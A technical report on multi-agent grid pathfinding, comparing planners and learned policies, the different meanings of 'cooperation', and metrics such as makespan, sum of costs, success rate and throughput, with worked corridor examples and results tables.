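# Measuring cooperation in multi-agent grid pathfinding: throughput, makespan and collision counts

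## The pathfinding problem and what cooperation means in it

Multi-agent pathfinding (MAPF) is the problem of moving a group of agents from their starting positions to their goals without collisions. The agents may be warehouse robots, vehicles that tow aircraft at an airport, or characters in a video game. The usual example is a warehouse, where mobile robots carry shelves and packages across a shared floor. An Amazon fulfilment centre can hold more than 4,000 of these robots, according to *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

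Researchers compare methods for this problem by how soon the agents reach their goals, how many goals they complete per timestep, and how many collisions they cause or attempt. Some also treat these numbers as a measure of how well the agents cooperate. Whether they measure cooperation depends on what "cooperate" means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

### The grid and its rules

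The standard version of the problem takes place on a grid of square cells, some of which hold obstacles. Time is divided into equal steps, and at each step all agents simultaneously either move to one of the four neighbouring cells or wait where they are. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019) established the field's common terms for this problem in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*. Their definitions apply to any graph (a set of places joined by links), but most benchmarks use grids.

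Stern and colleagues also defined the types of conflict, because different researchers had been forbidding different ones. Write π<sub>i</sub>[x] for the cell that agent i occupies after x timesteps. Agents i and j have a vertex conflict if π<sub>i</sub>[x] = π<sub>j</sub>[x], so that both are in the same cell at once. They have a swapping conflict if π<sub>i</sub>[x+1] = π<sub>j</sub>[x] and π<sub>j</sub>[x+1] = π<sub>i</sub>[x], so that they trade places. A following conflict needs only π<sub>i</sub>[x+1] = π<sub>j</sub>[x], so that one agent enters a cell as another leaves it. In a cycle conflict, several agents do this in a ring. Search-based planners mostly forbid vertex and swapping conflicts and allow following conflicts. Stern and colleagues used the same rules when they tested their own benchmark, and also allowed cycle conflicts.

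In this report, a collision is two agents in one cell at the same timestep, two agents swapping cells, or an agent moving into an obstacle. Many simulators prevent collisions by turning any move that would cause one into a wait, and such a move is called a blocked move. A collision shield is the rule or algorithm that changes these moves before the agents carry them out.

### One goal or a stream of goals

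In one-shot pathfinding, each agent has one goal, and the run ends when all agents are at their goals or time runs out. The usual scores are the makespan (the timestep at which the last agent arrives) and the sum of costs (the sum of the timesteps each agent needs). Agents that reach their goals either vanish from the map ("disappear at target") or, more commonly, stay there and can block other agents ("stay at target").

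An agent that reaches its goal early may have to leave it again to let another agent through. According to Stern and colleagues, the sum of costs usually counts every timestep until the agent reaches its goal for the last time. An agent that arrives at timestep 3, leaves at timestep 8 and returns for good at timestep 10 therefore adds 10 to the total, instead of the 3 it would have added by staying.

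In lifelong pathfinding, which is closer to how a warehouse works, an agent that reaches its goal immediately gets a new one. The run ends after a fixed number of timesteps, and the main score is throughput, the number of goals completed per timestep. Li, Tinka and colleagues (2020), in *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, assume that a separate system assigns the goals and that the planner does not know them all in advance.

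A method that works in one setting can fail in the other. A delivery robot drops its package and drives on, so a guarantee that every agent will reach its goal at some point is enough. A one-shot run with the stay-at-target rule needs a stronger guarantee, because all agents must be on their goals at the same time.

### Two agents in a corridor

A small example shows most of what makes the problem difficult. Cells 1 to 5 form a corridor one cell wide, with a single side bay off cell 3. Agent A must get from cell 1 to cell 5, and agent B from cell 5 to cell 1. Alone, each would need four timesteps. The best plan for the pair is as follows.

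| Timestep | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | cell 1 | cell 5 |
| 1 | cell 2 | cell 4 |
| 2 | waits in cell 2 | cell 3 |
| 3 | cell 3 | bay |
| 4 | cell 4 | cell 3 |
| 5 | cell 5, its goal | cell 2 |
| 6 | stays at its goal | cell 1, its goal |

A arrives at timestep 5 and B at timestep 6. Compared with their shortest paths on an empty map, A is delayed by one timestep and B by two.

No plan does better, because the agents can get past each other only if one stands in the bay while the other occupies cell 3. Whichever agent uses the bay needs two timesteps to reach cell 3 and a third to enter the bay, so the other cannot pass through cell 3 before timestep 3 or reach its goal before timestep 5. The agent in the bay can come out at timestep 4 at the earliest and then needs two more moves to reach its goal. The mirror-image plan, in which B waits and A takes the bay, is equally good.

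The plan also depends on the rules allowing following. At timestep 3, A enters cell 3 just as B leaves it, and at timestep 4, B enters a cell just as A leaves it. If the rules forbid this, the pair's best possible arrival times are timesteps 6 and 8.

The important choice comes at timestep 2, when cell 3, which lies on both agents' shortest paths, is free. Whichever agent takes it has to turn into the bay next, while the other waits one cell back. If A takes cell 3 and keeps trying to go straight to cell 5, B blocks it, and neither agent can reach its goal.

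### Who chooses the moves

*Where Paths Collide* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes two kinds of control. Under central control, one planner knows every agent's position and goal and plans all their paths. Under decentralized control, each agent i picks its own action from its local information. The survey writes this as a<sub>i</sub>(t) = δ<sub>i</sub>(Ω<sub>i</sub>(t)), where Ω<sub>i</sub> is the agent's information and δ<sub>i</sub> its decision rule.

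A central planner can in principle find the best joint plan, but with five options per agent, n agents have 5<sup>n</sup> joint moves at every timestep, or nearly ten million for ten agents. Practical planners therefore avoid searching all these combinations at once. Four of these planners recur in the comparisons of scores.

PIBT (Priority Inheritance with Backtracking) plans one timestep at a time. It ranks the agents and lets them reserve their next cells in order of rank. If a high-ranking agent wants a cell occupied by a lower-ranking one, the lower one temporarily inherits the higher priority and must move elsewhere, pushing a third agent along if necessary. If it can't, the first agent must try another move. *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding* (Okumura, Machida and colleagues, 2019) proves that every agent eventually reaches its goal under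 this rule, provided that any two neighbouring cells lie on a loop.

The corridor has no loop, and PIBT gets stuck in it. If A ranks higher, both agents advance one cell, then A takes cell 3 while B waits in cell 4. A then moves into cell 4 and forces B back into cell 5, which is A's goal. B cannot retreat further, so neither agent moves as long as A keeps the higher rank, and the bay behind A stays empty.

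LaCAM avoids this by searching over whole arrangements of the agents. Each node of its search lists every agent's position, and when the search reaches a dead end, it adds constraints that force particular agents into particular cells. Okumura (2022) proved that LaCAM finds a solution whenever one exists. LaCAM uses PIBT to generate each next arrangement. It solved all six small puzzle maps in a test where PIBT alone solved none.

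RHCR (Rolling-Horizon Collision Resolution), by Li and colleagues, plans paths for the lifelong setting. It replans all paths every few timesteps and resolves collisions only within a limited time window, because new goals will soon change the later parts of the paths. WPPL (Windowed Parallel PIBT-LNS) starts from a PIBT plan for such a window, then repeatedly replans the paths of groups of agents on many processor cores until the planning time runs out. Jiang and colleagues used it to win the overall track of the 2023 League of Robot Runners, a competition with up to 10,000 agents and one second of planning per timestep.

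These methods are still used as starting points. In *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026), researchers gave a coding agent implementations of PIBT and WPPL and had it search for better planners. Adapting these methods to real robots takes some work. PIBT assumes that an agent told to leave a cell leaves it immediately, but a robot may have to spend a timestep turning first. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) addresses this problem.

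A learned policy is a trained model that chooses each agent's next move. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark platform for comparing planners with learned policies, including the seven learned policies below. This report also discusses the papers on two of them, *SCRIMP* (2023) for the policy of the same name and *Learning Selective Communication for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Luo and Pan, 2021) for DCC.

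| Policy | Setting in POGEMA | Agents exchange messages | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCRIMP | one-shot | yes | Learns from rewards and by imitation; a built-in tie-break keeps the chosen moves free of collisions |
| DCC | one-shot | yes | Each agent consults only those neighbours whose presence changes its decision |
| Follower | lifelong | no | Each agent gets a route from an ordinary path search, and a learned policy chooses the actual moves |
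| MATS-LP | lifelong | no | Runs a tree search for each agent at every timestep, guided by learned policies |
| QMIX | both | no | General-purpose method; combines the agents' value estimates into one team value during training |
| QPLEX | both | no | Like QMIX, with a more flexible way of combining the estimates |
| MAMBA | both | yes | General-purpose method; learns a model of the environment and trains the agents with its help |

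The "local view" of these policies mostly limits what an agent knows about other agents, because all seven use a map of the obstacles, according to Skrynnik and colleagues. Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 200 papers and found that researchers test planners with 1,000 agents or more, but learned policies mostly with 10 to 100.

### Three meanings of cooperation

The term "cooperative" goes back to *Cooperative Pathfinding* (2005), in which Silver set out to improve how units move in strategy games. Silver called pathfinding cooperative when each agent has full knowledge of the other agents and their planned routes. In non-cooperative pathfinding, agents must guess where the others will go, and in antagonistic pathfinding, they try to stop each other from arriving. The distinction between cooperative and non-cooperative pathfinding therefore depends on what agents know about each other's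 plans, not on whether an agent gives any weight to the others' outcomes.

In Silver's planners, which are not central in the sense above, the agents search for paths one after another and enter each path in a shared reservation table. Later agents treat the reserved cells as impassable at those times. The simplest version, Cooperative A*, cannot solve the corridor. If A plans first, it reserves cell 3 for timestep 2, the earliest B could get there, and B never reaches the bay. If B plans first, the same happens to A. Silver gave an example of such a failure.

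A later version, WHCA*, plans only a short window ahead and varies the agents' priority order so that each has top priority for a while. Silver tested it on ten maze-like maps of 32 by 32 cells and counted the agents, rather than the runs, that reached their goals within 100 turns. With 100 agents, fewer than 2% failed, while about 20% failed on crowded maps with the method then standard in games. Silver attributed the difference to agents being able to "step aside and allow others to pass".

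Cooperation in pathfinding can mean several distinct things, one of which is sharing an objective. Skrynnik and colleagues define behaviour as cooperative when agents have a common reward or pursue the same goal. By that definition their own platform, which has "cooperative" in its title, is not clearly cooperative, and their comparison of environments lists it as "Mixed". Its basic reward gives an agent +1 for reaching its own goal and nothing when other agents reach theirs. Users can switch to a shared reward, which gives every agent the number of goals reached at that timestep divided by the number of agents.

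Another is resolving conflicts over cells. Greshler, Gordon and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Path Finding*, call the classical problem "inherently cooperative" simply because every agent has to arrive without colliding. This is better described as coordination, meaning that the agents' actions fit together. Even entirely selfish agents have reason to coordinate, since a blocked agent can't reach its goal. Greshler and colleagues also seem to find this usage weak, because they reserve "truly cooperative" for agents that help each other. In their example, one robot takes a box off a shelf, meets a second robot and hands the box over for delivery. Neither can finish the task alone, so this is a strong form of the shared objective, but it need not involve sacrifice.

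In the remaining sense, cooperation requires sacrifice, meaning that an agent gives way to its own disadvantage so that the team does better. The corridor involves less sacrifice than it seems to. The agent that takes the bay arrives at timestep 6 and the other at timestep 5, so giving way delays an agent by one timestep, while in a standoff neither agent reaches its goal. Two self-interested agents could therefore settle on the best plan and would disagree only about which of them takes the bay. The parked agent that leaves its goal to let another through is a purer case, because it has already arrived and, under the usual sum of costs, moving can only raise its own cost.

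An agent that moves aside for another may not have decided to do so. When a central planner moves a parked agent out of the way, it does so because the move improves the team's total, and the agent follows the plan. "Cooperative" then describes the plan rather than a disposition of the agents, which make no choices. Much the same is true of PIBT, where the lower-ranking agent makes way because the rule leaves it no alternative, and the top-ranking agent follows its own preference "even if that would delay all the other agents" (*Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT*, 2025).

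Learned policies are the case where it makes some sense to ask about an agent's disposition, because each agent picks its own move and could have picked another. What an agent learns to do for others depends on the reward, and one trained only on its own arrivals may still step aside when that gets it to its goal sooner. Researchers have done little so far with agents whose interests differ, and Wang and colleagues list pathfinding with mixed motives as a direction for future research.

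## Time to goal: makespan, sum of costs and success rate

The usual scores for one-shot pathfinding take no account of why an agent moved aside. They depend only on when the agents arrive and on whether all of them do. Let c<sub>i</sub> be the timestep at which agent i reaches its goal for the last time, l<sub>i</sub> the length of its shortest path when it has the map to itself, and n the number of agents. The scores are then:

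- makespan = max<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub>, the arrival time of the last agent
- sum of costs = c<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub> + … + c<sub>n</sub>
- delay of agent i = c<sub>i</sub> − l<sub>i</sub>
- success rate = the number of runs in which every agent reaches its goal within the time limit, divided by the number of all runs

### Scoring the corridor

The corridor's two best plans differ only in which agent uses the bay.

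| Score | B uses the bay | A uses the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival times (A, B) | 5, 6 | 6, 5 |
| Makespan | 6 | 6 |
| Sum of costs | 11 | 11 |
| Shortest-path total | 8 | 8 |
| Delays (A, B) | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Total delay | 3 | 3 |

The makespan and the sum of costs stay the same when the agents swap roles. The agents' individual delays differ, but the sum of costs combines them, so identifying which agent gave way requires a separate measurement.

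Total delay is the sum of costs minus the total length of the agents' shortest paths. Wang and colleagues list it among the field's metrics as the "sum of delay". The shortest-path total is the same for every plan with the same starts and goals, so the plan with the lowest sum of costs also has the lowest total delay. However, the percentage difference between two plans can be much larger in total delay. Suppose the shortest paths of 100 agents add up to 2,000 timesteps, and a planner reaches a sum of costs of 2,100 and a learned policy 2,200. The policy's sum of costs is less than 5% higher than the planner's, but its total delay is twice as high. On a large map, most of the sum of costs is travel that the agents would need anyway, so differences in how well they get past each other change it by only a few per cent.

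Delay is also an imperfect measure of cooperation. An agent accumulates delay when it takes a poor route across an empty floor, just as it does when it waits for a neighbour. Zero delay is also often impossible. Even the best possible plan for the corridor has a total delay of 3, which makes its sum of costs 37.5% higher than the shortest-path total.

To judge a plan fairly, one would therefore compare it with the best possible plan, which is hard to find. Yu and LaValle (2015), in *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, proved that minimising the makespan and minimising the total arrival time are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as the problem grows. They traced the difficulty to robots that need the same path in opposite directions, as A and B do. If any robot may serve any goal, fast exact algorithms exist. In the corridor, A and B would not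 have to move, since each already stands on the other's goal.

When researchers can't compute the optimal cost, they compare plans against a lower bound on it. *Tracking Progress in Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a website that records the cost S of the best plan submitted and the highest known lower bound L for each benchmark problem. The site reports the gap as (S − L) / L. A gap of zero means the plan is optimal, but a large gap may come from a bad plan or a weak bound.

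### When makespan and sum of costs disagree

The corridor's best plan is best on both scores, but some problems have no such plan, as a slightly larger example shows. One agent travels 10 steps along a straight lane from cell 0 to cell 10. Three other agents cross the lane at cells 2, 4 and 6, each to a goal just on the other side. Their shortest paths take 3, 5 and 7 steps, so each would reach its crossing cell at the same timestep as the lane agent.

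| Agent | Shortest path | Arrival if the lane agent never waits | Arrival if the lane agent waits once at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane agent | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Crosses at cell 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Crosses at cell 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Crosses at cell 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| **Makespan** | | **10** | **11** |
| **Sum of costs** | **25** | **28** | **26** |

A makespan of 10 is possible only if the lane agent never stops, so each of the others has to wait a timestep for it to pass. A sum of costs of 26 allows the team only one timestep of delay, and the lane agent has to take it because a wait by any other agent resolves only one of the three conflicts. So no plan has both the lowest makespan and the lowest sum of costs.

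The scores also differ on which plan is more cooperative. If cooperation means accepting a loss so that the team does better, the lane agent cooperates when it waits, because it loses one timestep and saves the others three. Waiting improves the sum of costs but worsens the makespan. Because the makespan depends only on the last arrival, it favours plans that give the agent with the longest journey the right of way, and it ignores the time of agents that would arrive earlier. The agent that crosses at cell 2 could delay its arrival until timestep 10 without changing the makespan.

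Yu and LaValle proved the general point with three robots that must all go the same way round an oval track with long sides of length x. One direction gives a total arrival time of 2x + 3 and a makespan of x + 1, and the other gives x + 12 and x + 4. For x = 20, the first direction has a total of 43 and a makespan of 21, and the second has a total of 32 and a makespan of 24. As x increases, the difference between the totals grows without limit, while the makespans stay three timesteps apart.

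Makespan and sum of costs loosely constrain each other. *A Summary of Adaptation of Techniques from Search-based Optimal Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) points out that the sum of costs is at least the makespan and at most the makespan times the number of agents. With four agents and a makespan of 10, the sum of costs can be anywhere from 10 to 40. The paper suggests reading the sum of costs as energy, with each agent using one unit per timestep until it reaches its goal.

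This reading assumes that a waiting robot uses as much energy as a moving one. Some researchers count only the moves, a score that Stern and colleagues call the sum of fuel. In the corridor, A makes four moves and B six, for a total of 10. Reducing the number of moves can make robots arrive later. In another of Yu and LaValle's examples, four robots can share a short path or send one robot the long way round. Sharing the path takes 12 steps in total and the arrival times add up to 18, while the detour raises the total to 13 steps but lowers the sum of arrival times to 16.

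The appropriate score depends on the task. According to Stern and colleagues, planners that translate the problem into a general-purpose format, such as a logic formula, have mostly minimised the makespan, while search-based planners have mostly minimised the sum of costs. *MAPF-HD* (2025) chooses the makespan for a practical reason. It deals with crowded spaces such as valet car parks, where only some agents have goals and the rest are in the way. Counting the timesteps of every obstructing agent would distort the sum of costs, so the paper measures only how soon the last agent with a goal arrives. This score does not count the moves that obstructing agents make to let others pass, however many there are.

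### What counts as a success

Makespan and sum of costs make sense only if every agent reaches its goal, so papers usually report a success rate next to them. A planner typically fails by running out of computing time before it finds a plan, in which case the agents never move. A learned policy can always produce a next move, and it fails when some agents haven't reached their goals by the last permitted timestep. Two methods with the same 80% success rate may therefore fail in quite different ways, and both rates depend on the limit the researchers chose for computing time or timesteps.

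Stern and colleagues proposed a way to measure success that avoids averaging. Each map in their benchmark has 25 scenarios, which are lists of start and goal cells. A researcher starts a scenario with two agents, adds one at a time until the planner can no longer solve the problem in reasonable time, and reports the largest number solved. The team tried this with ICBS, a planner that finds optimal plans, and a limit of 30 seconds. On one large video-game map, ICBS handled up to 22 agents in its best scenario but only 2 in its worst. On an empty 48 by 48 grid, the range was 18 to 118. The difficulty of a problem therefore depends heavily on where the agents start and finish, even on the same map with the same number of agents.

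The term "success rate" has two meanings. Shen and colleagues use it for the percentage of problems solved with a given number of agents, where a problem is solved only if every agent has a path to its goal. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, it is the share of agents that are at their goals at the final timestep, for both planners and learned methods. Silver's early experiments also counted agents rather than problems, and *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) does the same for its navigation tasks.

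The success rate by agents can be very different from the success rate by runs. If one agent out of 100 gets stuck in every run, the success rate is 99% by agents and 0% by runs. Even when failures are rare, the rate by runs drops quickly as teams grow. If each agent independently has a 99% chance of arriving, about 90% of runs with 10 agents succeed, but only about 37% of runs with 100.

Counting the agents that reach their goals suits problems where the aim is to get as many agents as possible to their goals before a deadline, a kind of problem that Stern and colleagues mention. *HM3D-M3* (2026), a benchmark in which a team searches buildings for several objects, similarly counts the objects found. Current methods rarely find all of them, so the share of fully successful runs would be near zero.

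The rate by agents, however, is a lenient measure of cooperation. Under the stay-at-target rule, agents that arrive early can park in a doorway and shut the rest out. The rate by agents still counts the early agents as successes, while the rate by runs counts the whole run as a failure.

### Averages over runs that never finish

In a failed run, at least one agent has no arrival time, so the run has no makespan to average. Common ways to handle this are to drop failed runs, enter them at the time limit, or compare methods only on the runs that all of them finished. The choice can change which method comes out ahead.

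Suppose two methods each do ten runs, eight easy and two hard. Method X finishes all ten, with a makespan of 20 timesteps in the easy runs and 60 in the hard ones. Method Y has a makespan of 18 in the easy runs and never finishes the hard ones.

| Treatment of failed runs | Average makespan of X | Average makespan of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 28 | 18 |
| Enter them at a time limit of 100 | 28 | 34.4 |
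| Enter them at a time limit of 64 | 28 | 27.2 |
| Compare only the runs that both finished | 20 | 18 |

Y wins by a wide margin if failed runs are excluded, although it fails a fifth of the time. Moore (2023) ran into this problem in *Local Minima Drive Communications in Cooperative Interaction*, in an experiment where two agents jointly steered one vehicle around barriers to a target, one controlling its horizontal position and the other its vertical position. Although the task is not grid pathfinding, an agent already lined up with the target closely resembles the parked agent, because it may have to give up its position to free a partner stuck behind a barrier.

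Moore compared four levels of cooperation, stopping any run that lasted longer than 30 seconds and leaving it out of the solution times. At the lowest level, an agent that could not detect the target moved at random. Solution times at this level were low because 64% of runs did not finish, which left only the easy ones in the average. The share of unfinished runs fell to 13% when agents that had arrived also backed off for a stuck partner, and to 0.6% with two more cooperation rules.

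Moore therefore combined both numbers into one, log(ST<sup>1 + f</sup>), where ST is the mean solution time, f is the share of unfinished runs, and lower is better. With this formula, the ranking improved steadily with the level of cooperation. However, the trade-off between speed and failure is arbitrary. A pair that always finishes, in 10 seconds on average, ties with a pair that fails 64% of the time and takes about 4 seconds when it succeeds, although the first is better for someone who needs the vehicle to arrive.

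Scoring failed runs at the time limit avoids the worst of this, but the average then depends on the limit. A standoff in the corridor with a limit of 100 timesteps has a makespan of 100 and a sum of costs of 200, and both numbers double if the limit does. In the table, lowering the limit from 100 to 64 puts Y ahead of X, although both methods behave as before. Capping also narrows real differences, because a method that would have needed ten times the limit gets the same score as one that just missed it. *MGCBS* (2024), which presents a planner for agents with several goals each, sets the computing time of a failed case to the 60-second limit and notes that failures therefore flatten the measured speedup.

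Comparing methods only on problems that all of them solved gives a fairer measure of plan quality. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) compares the costs of two planners this way. For computing time, it plots the number of problems solved instead of an average, because averages jump up and down as the problems get bigger and success rates fall. However, the problems that all methods solve are the easy ones, where agents seldom get in each other's way, and adding one weak method shrinks the set used to compare all the others.

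It also requires knowing which problems each method solved, and Shen and colleagues found that papers rarely publish this. The standard benchmark contains more than 1.5 million problems, but none of the eight recent planners whose experiments they tabulated had been tested on more than 21,075.

Their tests show that a planner can solve more problems than another but find worse plans. With a minute per problem, LaCAM, which searches over whole arrangements of agents, solved more problems on room and game maps than LNS2, which starts from colliding paths and repairs them. But LNS2 found better plans on every type of map, and LaCAM's plan was the best only where no other planner had found one. By success rate, LaCAM does better on those room and game maps, but LNS2 does better by average cost on problems both solved.

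Fejziaj, Hassona and Marszalek (2026) found a similar split in *On dynamic multi-agent pathfinding methods*. They compared six planners on eight maps with up to ten agents, while obstacles appeared and vanished during the run. Their own method, A**, which keeps several alternative routes ready for each agent, had the lowest sum of costs at every team size from one to nine, beating the next best method by 0.4% to 8.5%. But at least one agent failed to reach its goal within 500 timesteps in 21% of A**'s runs, against 9% for WHCA*, Silver's windowed planner. If the averages cover only finished runs, part of A**'s small lead could come from leaving out its failed runs.

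Some runs fail because an agent does not wait. Fejziaj and colleagues explain that A** may declare a path impossible when other agents have reserved all the neighbouring cells, even though waiting a few timesteps would clear the way. The sum of costs of the finished runs does not include these failures.

The simplest safeguard is to report several numbers. *PACT* (2026), which studies combinatorial problems that teams of agents solve together, reports the success rate, the cost over all runs including penalties for failure, and the cost over successful runs alone. Skrynnik and colleagues instead use a fixed penalty in the POGEMA benchmark, scoring every unsolved run as zero, including those on its small puzzle maps.

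### From timesteps to seconds

All of these scores count timesteps, and in the standard grid model turning takes no time. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* uses a model in which a robot can move only in the direction it faces and a quarter turn takes one timestep.

Suppose A and B start out facing each other in the corridor. B drives to cell 3, turns, enters the bay, turns around, comes out, turns again and drives to its goal, arriving at timestep 10. A has to wait for B to leave cell 3, and arrives at timestep 6. Compared with the original model, the makespan rises from 6 to 10, the sum of costs from 11 to 16, and B's delay from 2 to 6, so giving way now more than doubles B's journey time.

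*Analyzing Planner Design Trade-Offs for MAPF Under ADG-Based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, ICAPS 2026) examines how much this matters in practice. They ran plans in SMART, a physics simulator for large groups of robots. The simulated robots are 35 centimetres wide, drive at up to half a metre per second and turn at up to 30 degrees per second, on cells one metre across. A robot needs at least two seconds to cross a cell and at least three for a quarter turn. On a journey of five cells east and five cells north, a staircase-shaped path has nine turns and an L-shaped path has one. Both take 10 timesteps on the grid, but the eight extra turns make the staircase at least 24 seconds slower.

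The SMART simulator converts each plan into a list of which actions must come before which, and robots follow that order instead of the plan's timing. A robot that is due second at a shared cell waits until the first one has left, however late that is. This prevents collisions, but one slow robot can hold up several others.

For the first experiment, the researchers used six maps, three team sizes per map, and five sets of starts and goals for each. The planner MAPF-LNS improved its plan step by step for up to 60 seconds, and they executed every intermediate plan in the simulator to get many plans for the same problem with different sums of costs. They then compared each plan's sum of costs with its average execution time, which is the robots' total simulated time divided by the number of robots.

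Sum of costs and execution time had a strong, roughly linear positive correlation across all maps and team sizes. But plans with the same sum of costs could differ noticeably in execution time. To find out what else affected it, Yan and colleagues fitted quadratic regressions that predict execution time from features of the plan.

| Information used for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Number of robots | 43.2% |
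| Number of turns | 17.9% |
| Sum of costs | 17.8% |
| Sum of costs and number of robot pairs that depend on each other's order | 16.2% |
| Sum of costs and number of turns | 7.0% |
| All six features | 3.4% |

The sum of costs was the best single predictor, but the number of turns, which the standard score ignores, did almost as well. Adding inputs to a regression tends to improve its fit, so the drop to 3.4% is partly to be expected. The drop from 17.8% to 7.0% after adding a single feature is harder to explain this way, especially since adding the number of dependent pairs barely helped. Here the sum of costs seems to miss more about how individual robots move than about how many have to wait for one another.

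A further experiment compared planners that model the robots' movement with different degrees of realism. Planners that took turns into account cut the average execution time by 27–33% compared with planners using the standard model, and modelling speed and acceleration as well cut it by another 17–20%. Plans from the more realistic models were faster even when the standard planner's plan had the lowest possible sum of costs, which is the benchmark's own score. A plan that is suboptimal on that score can therefore cut execution time by a third.

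The more realistic models make planning harder. Modelling turns reduced the largest number of robots that the planner could handle by up to 40%, which lowers the success rate at any given team size. The benefit of realism also depends on the map. In the warehouse, modelling speed and acceleration added little to modelling turns alone. Yan and colleagues suspect that this is because the robots' paths there shared fewer cells than on the other maps, so the robots had fewer chances to slow each other down.

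## Throughput: goals completed per timestep

Makespan and sum of costs suit one-shot runs, but researchers use throughput for lifelong runs. If the agents complete G goals in T timesteps, their throughput is G / T.

### Run length

The corridor becomes a lifelong problem if each agent that reaches one end gets the other end as its next goal. A and B then have to pass each other repeatedly. In the best plan, they take turns using the bay, starting with B. A arrives at timestep 5 and B at 6, then B arrives at 10 and A at 11, and they keep completing two goals every five timesteps.

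| Run length | Goals completed | Throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 39 | 0.39 |
| No limit | | 0.40 |

The agents complete no goals in the first four timesteps, so each of these runs ends one goal short of what the steady rate would give. The missing goal lowers throughput more in shorter runs.

No plan can exceed 0.4 goals per timestep. Each agent can complete only one goal between passes, because the other agent always stands between it and the opposite end. After a pass, the agent that was in cell 3 needs two timesteps to reach its end, two to return and one to enter the bay, so the next pass can happen five timesteps later. The agent that was in the bay would need six, so throughput would fall to 0.33 if the same agent gave way every time. Taking turns gives the team higher throughput here, but on larger maps throughput can be high even when some agents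 complete no goals.

Choe (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields*, trains a policy directly on throughput and defines it as a long-run rate:

ρ = lim<sub>T→∞</sub> (1/T) · E[r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>T</sub>]

Here r<sub>t</sub> is the total number of goals the agents complete at timestep t, and E is the average over the random elements of the run. The start-up loss vanishes in the limit, but experiments have finite length. Skrynnik and colleagues stop lifelong runs in POGEMA after 256 timesteps. On their city maps, an agent completes only about five or six goals per run even with the best method, so its unfinished last journey can lower its score by several per cent.

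Short runs can also overstate a method's throughput, because traffic jams take time to form. Choe tested the policy with 10,000 agents on a map of Paris. It completed 33.8 goals per timestep over 2,500 timesteps, but only 23.4 over 10,000. If the first quarter of the long runs went as well as the short runs, the rest averaged about 20. Choe observed agents piling up in one part of the map, which seems to be a large cul-de-sac. The strongest competing method had lower throughput than the policy in the short runs but higher throughput in the long ones.

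### The ceiling set by the map

Suppose a map has two rooms connected only by a door one cell wide, and every task requires one crossing. Only one agent can stand in the door at each timestep, so agents can make at most T crossings in T timesteps. Throughput therefore cannot exceed 1 goal per timestep, no matter how many agents there are or how well they cooperate.

Travel distance also limits throughput. If the shortest path to a new goal takes d timesteps on average, N agents can complete at most N/d goals per timestep. With d = 20, the limit is 0.5 for ten agents and 1 for twenty. Beyond twenty agents, the door keeps throughput from rising above 1. With 200 agents, each agent can therefore complete at most one goal every 200 timesteps on average, a tenth of the maximum rate in a team of twenty, even if no agent makes a mistake.

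More generally, if a bottleneck is c cells wide and a fraction p of the tasks must cross it once, throughput cannot exceed c/p. For example, a one-cell door that half of the tasks must cross allows at most 2 goals per timestep.

Traffic in both directions makes the door's limit harder to reach. Agents going the same way can pass through it one per timestep. But an agent that has just left the door occupies the only cell from which an oncoming agent could enter. The oncoming agent has to wait for that cell to clear, step into it and then enter the door, so it enters three timesteps after the previous agent did. If agents cross in groups of k, alternating directions, a full cycle of 2k crossings takes 2k + 4 timesteps, and the ceiling is k/(k + 2) crossings per timestep.

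| Group size | Highest possible throughput |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.83 |

A rule that lets one agent through from each side in turn achieves only a third of the door's capacity. Letting larger groups through in turn increases throughput, although some agents then wait longer at the door.

Choe found a similar effect in a simulated warehouse with narrow passages and 400 agents. One version of the policy considered only the next move when choosing a route, and another considered the next four. Agents that considered one move entered a passage from both ends and turned back when they met, while with four moves, traffic in the passage that Choe examined ran almost entirely in one direction. Across all passages, the share of agents that left by the side they had entered fell from 12.3% to 7.1%, and throughput rose from 8.38 to 9.17 goals per timestep. Choe suggests that looking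 further ahead helps a one-way convention to form, but has not shown that the convention accounts for the whole gain.

### Adding agents

When a team has N agents and each needs τ timesteps per goal on average, throughput is roughly N/τ. Adding agents increases τ because they get in each other's way. Throughput therefore rises steeply at first, then flattens, and falls once τ grows faster than N.

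Skrynnik and colleagues measured the rising part of this curve on 128 tiles of 64 by 64 cells cut from city maps. The learned policies had not trained on these maps. The table shows eight of the ten methods, including two not yet described. IQL trains each agent independently, and VDN trains the agents on the sum of their value estimates.

| Method | 64 agents | 128 agents | 192 agents | 256 agents | Fall in throughput per agent, 64 to 256 |
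|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHCR | 1.57 | 3.00 | 4.22 | 5.13 | 18% |
| MATS-LP | 1.57 | 2.98 | 4.04 | 4.69 | 25% |
| Follower | 1.50 | 2.82 | 3.95 | 4.81 | 20% |
| QPLEX | 1.47 | 2.67 | 3.61 | 4.22 | 28% |
| QMIX | 1.36 | 2.54 | 3.46 | 4.03 | 26% |
| VDN | 1.12 | 2.26 | 2.81 | 2.85 | 36% |
| IQL | 1.10 | 1.94 | 2.32 | 2.37 | 46% |
| MAMBA | 1.02 | 1.42 | 2.05 | 2.46 | 40% |

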